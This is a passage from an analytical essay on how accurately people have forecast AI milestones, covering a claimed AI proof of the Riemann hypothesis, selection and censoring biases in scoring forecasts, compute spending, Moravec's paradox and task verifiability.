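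Publication will take longer. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper, only code and a four-page note. Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. No journal could referee that in the usual way. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to extract and explain the ideas. If they do most of the rewriting themselves, a judge may doubt that an AI produced the published proof independently, so meeting one of Metaculus's conditions could make it harder to meet the other.

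The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so code that nobody can follow does not count. This is a serious view of what mathematics is for, but few of the forecasts depend on it. Survey respondents were asked what AI could prove, and the computer checks settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

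The journal requirement means that Metaculus's date of December 2035 may still turn out to be reasonable, but it is strange that the date moved later. In January 2025, the median was December 2033, and Metaculus gave a 39% chance of an answer before 2030. In a copy of the page from June 2026, the median was two years later and the chance had fallen to 26.5%, although AI had won IMO gold in the meantime. There were only 14 forecasters at the first date and 17 at the second, so a few new arrivals could have caused the change.

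The 2016 research task is the hardest to judge. The word "routinely" in its description no longer seems to be an obstacle after OpenAI released 706 results at once. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported in November that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. But a contribution is not autonomous work, and the survey also required AI to generate the theorems, whereas the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked. The 2023 paper's short description of the task leaves out this requirement, much as the label for Go put the limit on training games in brackets.

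AI may already do some of this. A figure such as the 3/8 in the weaker Riemann result is usually found only while working out the proof, and a 17-million-line proof contains a vast number of intermediate theorems that nobody had stated before. But choosing a new question that other mathematicians would find interesting is a different skill, and none of the headline results tested it.

Writing up the work is another possible obstacle. Ajeya Cotra had predicted that in 2026 AI would write from scratch a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. In her August review she called the result ambiguous. By then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people told her the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper alone. The 2016 question required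 only publishable theorems, so poor writing would not rule out success. If a leading lab could meet the whole standard within a year, the task was already feasible in 2026, about 33 years before the median date.

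## Why forecasts err in different directions

Forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis decades too late and a robot that folds laundry like a shop assistant years too early. General optimism or pessimism can't explain both errors. Some of the difference comes from how people collect and count forecasts, and some from how AI develops.

### Which misses people remember

People are more likely to hear about milestones that arrive earlier than forecast, because a program that beats a champion years ahead of schedule is news, while a forecast date that passes without the event often leaves nothing to report. This can distort their view of forecasters. Suppose forty forecasts miss, twenty because the event came early and twenty because it came late. If people remember half of the early arrivals and a tenth of the late ones, they will recall ten early and two late, and conclude that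 forecasters usually underestimate the speed of progress.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about forecasts ten or more years ahead rest on anecdotes. Believers in long-range forecasting list predictions that look prescient, and sceptics list failures. Neither list can show how often such forecasts are right, because nobody has counted the forecasts left out.

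A list of questions fixed in advance can give a more representative sample of forecasts, because it includes failures that drew little attention. Brundage published his forecasts for 2017 early that year and later scored the eleven that had come due. His stated confidence levels imply that he expected about 7.75 to be right, and seven were. All four misses overestimated progress, on a hard Atari game, speech recognition, StarCraft, and transferring skills from one task to another. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol the year before, and anyone going by the headlines would have thought AI forecasts were too cautious. Eleven forecasts by one person are a small sample, however.

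People also remember milestones that arrived later than forecast. Simon and Newell's chess prediction and Elon Musk's promises about driverless cars are famous because they failed. Selecting memorable cases probably exaggerates forecasters' errors more reliably than it skews them in one direction. Fixed lists are selective too, since survey designers mostly ask about things AI can't yet do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also warns that people may build benchmarks in areas that are about to improve. The error rate on a fixed list may therefore differ from the rate for AI as a whole.

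### Milestones that have not arrived yet

If ten milestones each have a median forecast of ten years and a scorer checks them after six, any that have arrived came early, because the forecast date is still four years away. A scorer who counts only those milestones will always find that the forecasters were too cautious, whether or not they were.

The other milestones are also evidence, since each has gone six years without arriving. A simple survival estimate includes them by assuming that a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. The yearly rate is the number of arrivals divided by the total years of waiting, and the median wait is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate. If three milestones arrived after 2, 4 and 6 years, they account for 12 years of waiting and the other seven for 42. The rate is then 3/54, or 0.056 a year, and the estimated median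 wait is 12.5 years.

| Arrived by year six | Their average wait | Total years of waiting | Estimated median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 4 years | 58 | 40 years |
| 3 of 10 | 4 years | 54 | 12.5 years |
| 6 of 10 | 4 years | 48 | 5.5 years |

In all three rows, the milestones that arrived came six years ahead of the median forecast, so the arrivals alone don't show how the forecasters' errors differed. Including the milestones that have not arrived shows that the forecasters were far too optimistic in the top row and too cautious in the bottom one.

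The middle row roughly matches what a good forecaster should expect, since with a median of ten years and a constant yearly chance of arrival, 34% of milestones arrive within six years. The estimate of 12.5 years also assumes a constant chance. If the chance instead rises in proportion to the time elapsed, as it might while a technology matures, the same three arrivals imply a median of 8.4 years. So three arrivals in ten cannot show whether a ten-year median was too early or too late.

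Scott Alexander's tally of nine early arrivals and no late ones, measured against the 2022 survey's medians, is subject to this censoring. But censoring can't explain errors on questions with a fixed deadline that has passed. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, so its success was a surprise regardless of which other milestones are still open.

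### When a company spends heavily on one target

Forecasters can extend past progress, but they seldom know that a company is about to spend heavily on one task. This is partly why their forecasts for Go were wrong. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the computing power used to train 123 notable systems since 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. From late 2015 a few systems, starting with AlphaGo, used 10 to 100 times as much as the trend implied.

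Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3. If these are roughly right, DeepMind spent several times as much on a board game in 2017 as OpenAI spent on training GPT-3 in 2020. Computing power for language and vision systems grew steadily, but for games, plausible growth rates ranged from zero to more than tenfold a year. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that researchers may have pushed forward less systematically in games than in other areas. This could explain why Go, which a company paid to pursue, arrived earlier than forecast, while Angry Birds, which had no such funding, arrived later.

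A forecast that extrapolates a trend can come true because a system used more computing power than the forecaster expected. Brundage extended the trend in Atari scores and predicted that the best system's median score in 2017 would be 300–500% of a professional tester's, on a scale where random play counts as zero. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier programs had. The best score he found from a system with computing power similar to those earlier programs was 223%.

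Larger jumps have occurred in the history of technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. About a third of the trends contained such a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) treats that share as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends where they suspected jumps.

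Some of the jumps came from spending on a single goal. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, then produced one about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

Other sudden jumps came from thresholds. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone could have predicted this jump by following aircraft, but not from the crossing record alone. A yes-or-no milestone also has a threshold, so it doesn't show a program's steady improvement until the program wins.

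The trends in AI that Grace's team examined were much smoother. Chess program ratings never ran more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018, and a four-year lead in 2008 was unusual enough for Grace to mention. Go was not among the published cases, although Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* notes that AI Impacts had called it a "particularly important one" to check. AlphaGo was roughly six years ahead of the trend when it beat Lee, less than the ten years AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump.

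Unexpected spending on computing power also explains little of the error in forecasts about language models. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, only slightly faster than the fourfold a year implied by the six-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues measured. This rapid growth was public knowledge by 2021, when forecasters badly underestimated the following year's score on the MATH benchmark. A forecaster can know roughly how much computing power labs will use without knowing how well the resulting models will perform.

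### Which tasks AI learns first

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Seeing and walking feel easy only because everyone is so good at them. Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution, which has been improving perception and movement for a billion years and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000.

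Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) refined the explanation. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while recording the connections in a brain would take roughly 100 terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have stored the skills themselves and must have improved the way the brain learns them. AI has worse methods for learning these old skills, but it can compensate where it has far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, as it does with written language. Erdil predicted that AI would automate much of mathematics, software and digital art before the work of plumbers and surgeons. The proofs of 2026 support his prediction about mathematics, and they are stronger evidence because he made it before they appeared.

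A newer argument, made in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is that a task is easy to train for if people agree on what a good answer is, and if a check takes seconds, runs on many answers at once, gives a reliable result and can rank one answer above another. Karpathy's *Verifiability* similarly argues that a system must be able to practice the task by starting again, making many attempts and getting an automatic score for each. Mathematics suits this well because a proof checker can accept or reject a formal argument without human help.

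Measured rates of progress fit the argument. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling about every three months in mathematics contests and every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving system. At those rates, task length would increase 256-fold in two years in mathematics contests but only slightly more than double in self-driving.

These arguments imply an order in which AI will learn tasks, so they explain forecasting errors only if forecasters expected a different order, as the survey's respondents did in 2016. Their median forecast was 5.6 years for laundry and 33.8 years for the Putnam mathematics competition, although Moravec had argued for the opposite order nearly three decades earlier. They would have made smaller errors on both if they had agreed with him.

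Other tasks are harder to fit. In the table, "early" and "late" compare the outcome with the 2016 median date.

| Task | Cheap automatic check | Abundant text to learn from | Depends on seeing or moving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | Yes | Yes | No | Early |
| Short Python programs | Yes | Yes | No | Early |
| High-school history essay | No | Yes | No | Early |
| StarCraft 2 from video | Yes | No | Partly | Late |
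| Angry Birds | Yes | No | Partly | Late |
| Five-kilometre race | Yes | No | Yes | Early |
| Folding laundry | No | No | Yes | Late |

StarCraft and Angry Birds don't fit the argument about checking well. Both are digital, a program can restart them at any time, and scoring is automatic. Lack of effort may explain Angry Birds, since no large lab seems to have tried hard at it, but it can't explain StarCraft, on which DeepMind spent millions. A better explanation for StarCraft is that a player takes thousands of actions before learning who won, so each game gives little information about which actions were good. Even when results are easy to check, some tasks need far more practice than others.

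Difficulty with vision may be part of the problem even for tasks on a screen. METR found that in tests of using a computer by sight, the tasks AI could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter than those it could handle in mathematics and software. In one of those tests, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. This could help explain AI's difficulty with Angry Birds, where a player has to judge angles and unstable towers. It doesn't explain why AlphaStar fell short of the champions, because AlphaStar received a list of units from the game.

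The race doesn't fit Moravec's paradox, since running is an ancient skill. How easily a robot's attempts can be checked may explain the result better. A stopwatch can score a runner, and a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. To practise laundry, a robot needs someone or something to judge each folded shirt and crumple it again, and cloth is difficult to simulate.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If those tasks are left out, the rest will seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. The objection also applies to the seven rows above, because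 they were selected after the results were known.

Narayanan also wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning able to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was still "very much unsolved". In mathematics, this claim looked wrong within the year. But he had suggested that a lack of automatic checks might be what limits AI's reasoning, and mathematics is the science where answers are easiest to check automatically. Law would be a fairer test of his view, because no program can determine which of a million arguments is best.

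### Strict conditions and missing ones

Strict wording, such as the video-only condition for StarCraft or the limit on practice for Go, can delay the verdict that a milestone has been met after the ability seems to be there. It causes a forecasting error only when forecasters and judges read it differently. The respondents could see the conditions, so if they allowed for the extra difficulty, strict wording should have shifted their forecasts as much as it shifted the outcome, with no bias in either direction.

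A missing condition can make a forecast count as correct. Brundage counted his main Atari forecast as correct because he had set no limit on computing power, and it would have failed if he had. He also forecast that a program using deep learning would finish in the top three of a StarCraft tournament, but the best one came fourth.

### From narrow milestones to human-level AI

Forecasters who predicted narrow milestones well may also deserve trust on human-level AI, because both forecasts depend on judging how fast the field is moving. Someone who expected slow progress in essays, code and mathematics probably expected human-level AI late for the same reasons, and those reasons have turned out to be wrong. Levermore cites some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, but found none on whether it carries over from short-range forecasts to long-range ones.

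The best long-range evidence comes from world politics. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range, so short-range skill gave some indication of how accurate forecasts would remain at long range. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a reply to the study, suggests that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the subject is technical and a well-informed outsider will miss things. AI is technical too, and in the 2022 tournament AI experts did better than superforecasters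 on the language benchmarks.

One important weakness of the comparison is that Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that seldom change, so a forecast of "no change" was usually right. Human-level AI would be an unprecedented change, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from. Muehlhauser points out that most questions in Tetlock's better-known tournaments ran for only one to six months. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no link between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

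Human-level AI is also a less definite event than a narrow milestone. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a program that did well only on IQ tests, or only at chess, would count. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such targets with a forecast in a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which extended the trend in chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly gave 1997 as the year a program would overtake Garry Kasparov. There is no agreed rating for general intelligence that could be extended in the same way. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Brundage reviewed earlier research and concluded that forecasts generally do better when they are short-term, quantitative and based on a model. Forecasts of human-level AI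 often have none of these features.

Even perfect forecasts of narrow tasks can leave the date of human-level AI uncertain. Suppose human-level AI requires ten skills, and a forecaster correctly gives each a median of ten years, with the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If the skills arrive independently, the chance of having all ten after ten years is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, and it doesn't reach 50% until year 39. If a single advance brings all ten at once, the median stays at ten years. A good record on the separate skills doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

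The date of human-level AI then depends mostly on whichever skills AI acquires last, and METR makes the same point about automating the economy. A forecaster's success in predicting milestones for essays and code is weak evidence about when those last skills will arrive. The late milestones may be more informative, and how fast robots are improving at laundry could be a better guide to human-level AI than another solved benchmark, unless the definition leaves out physical work.
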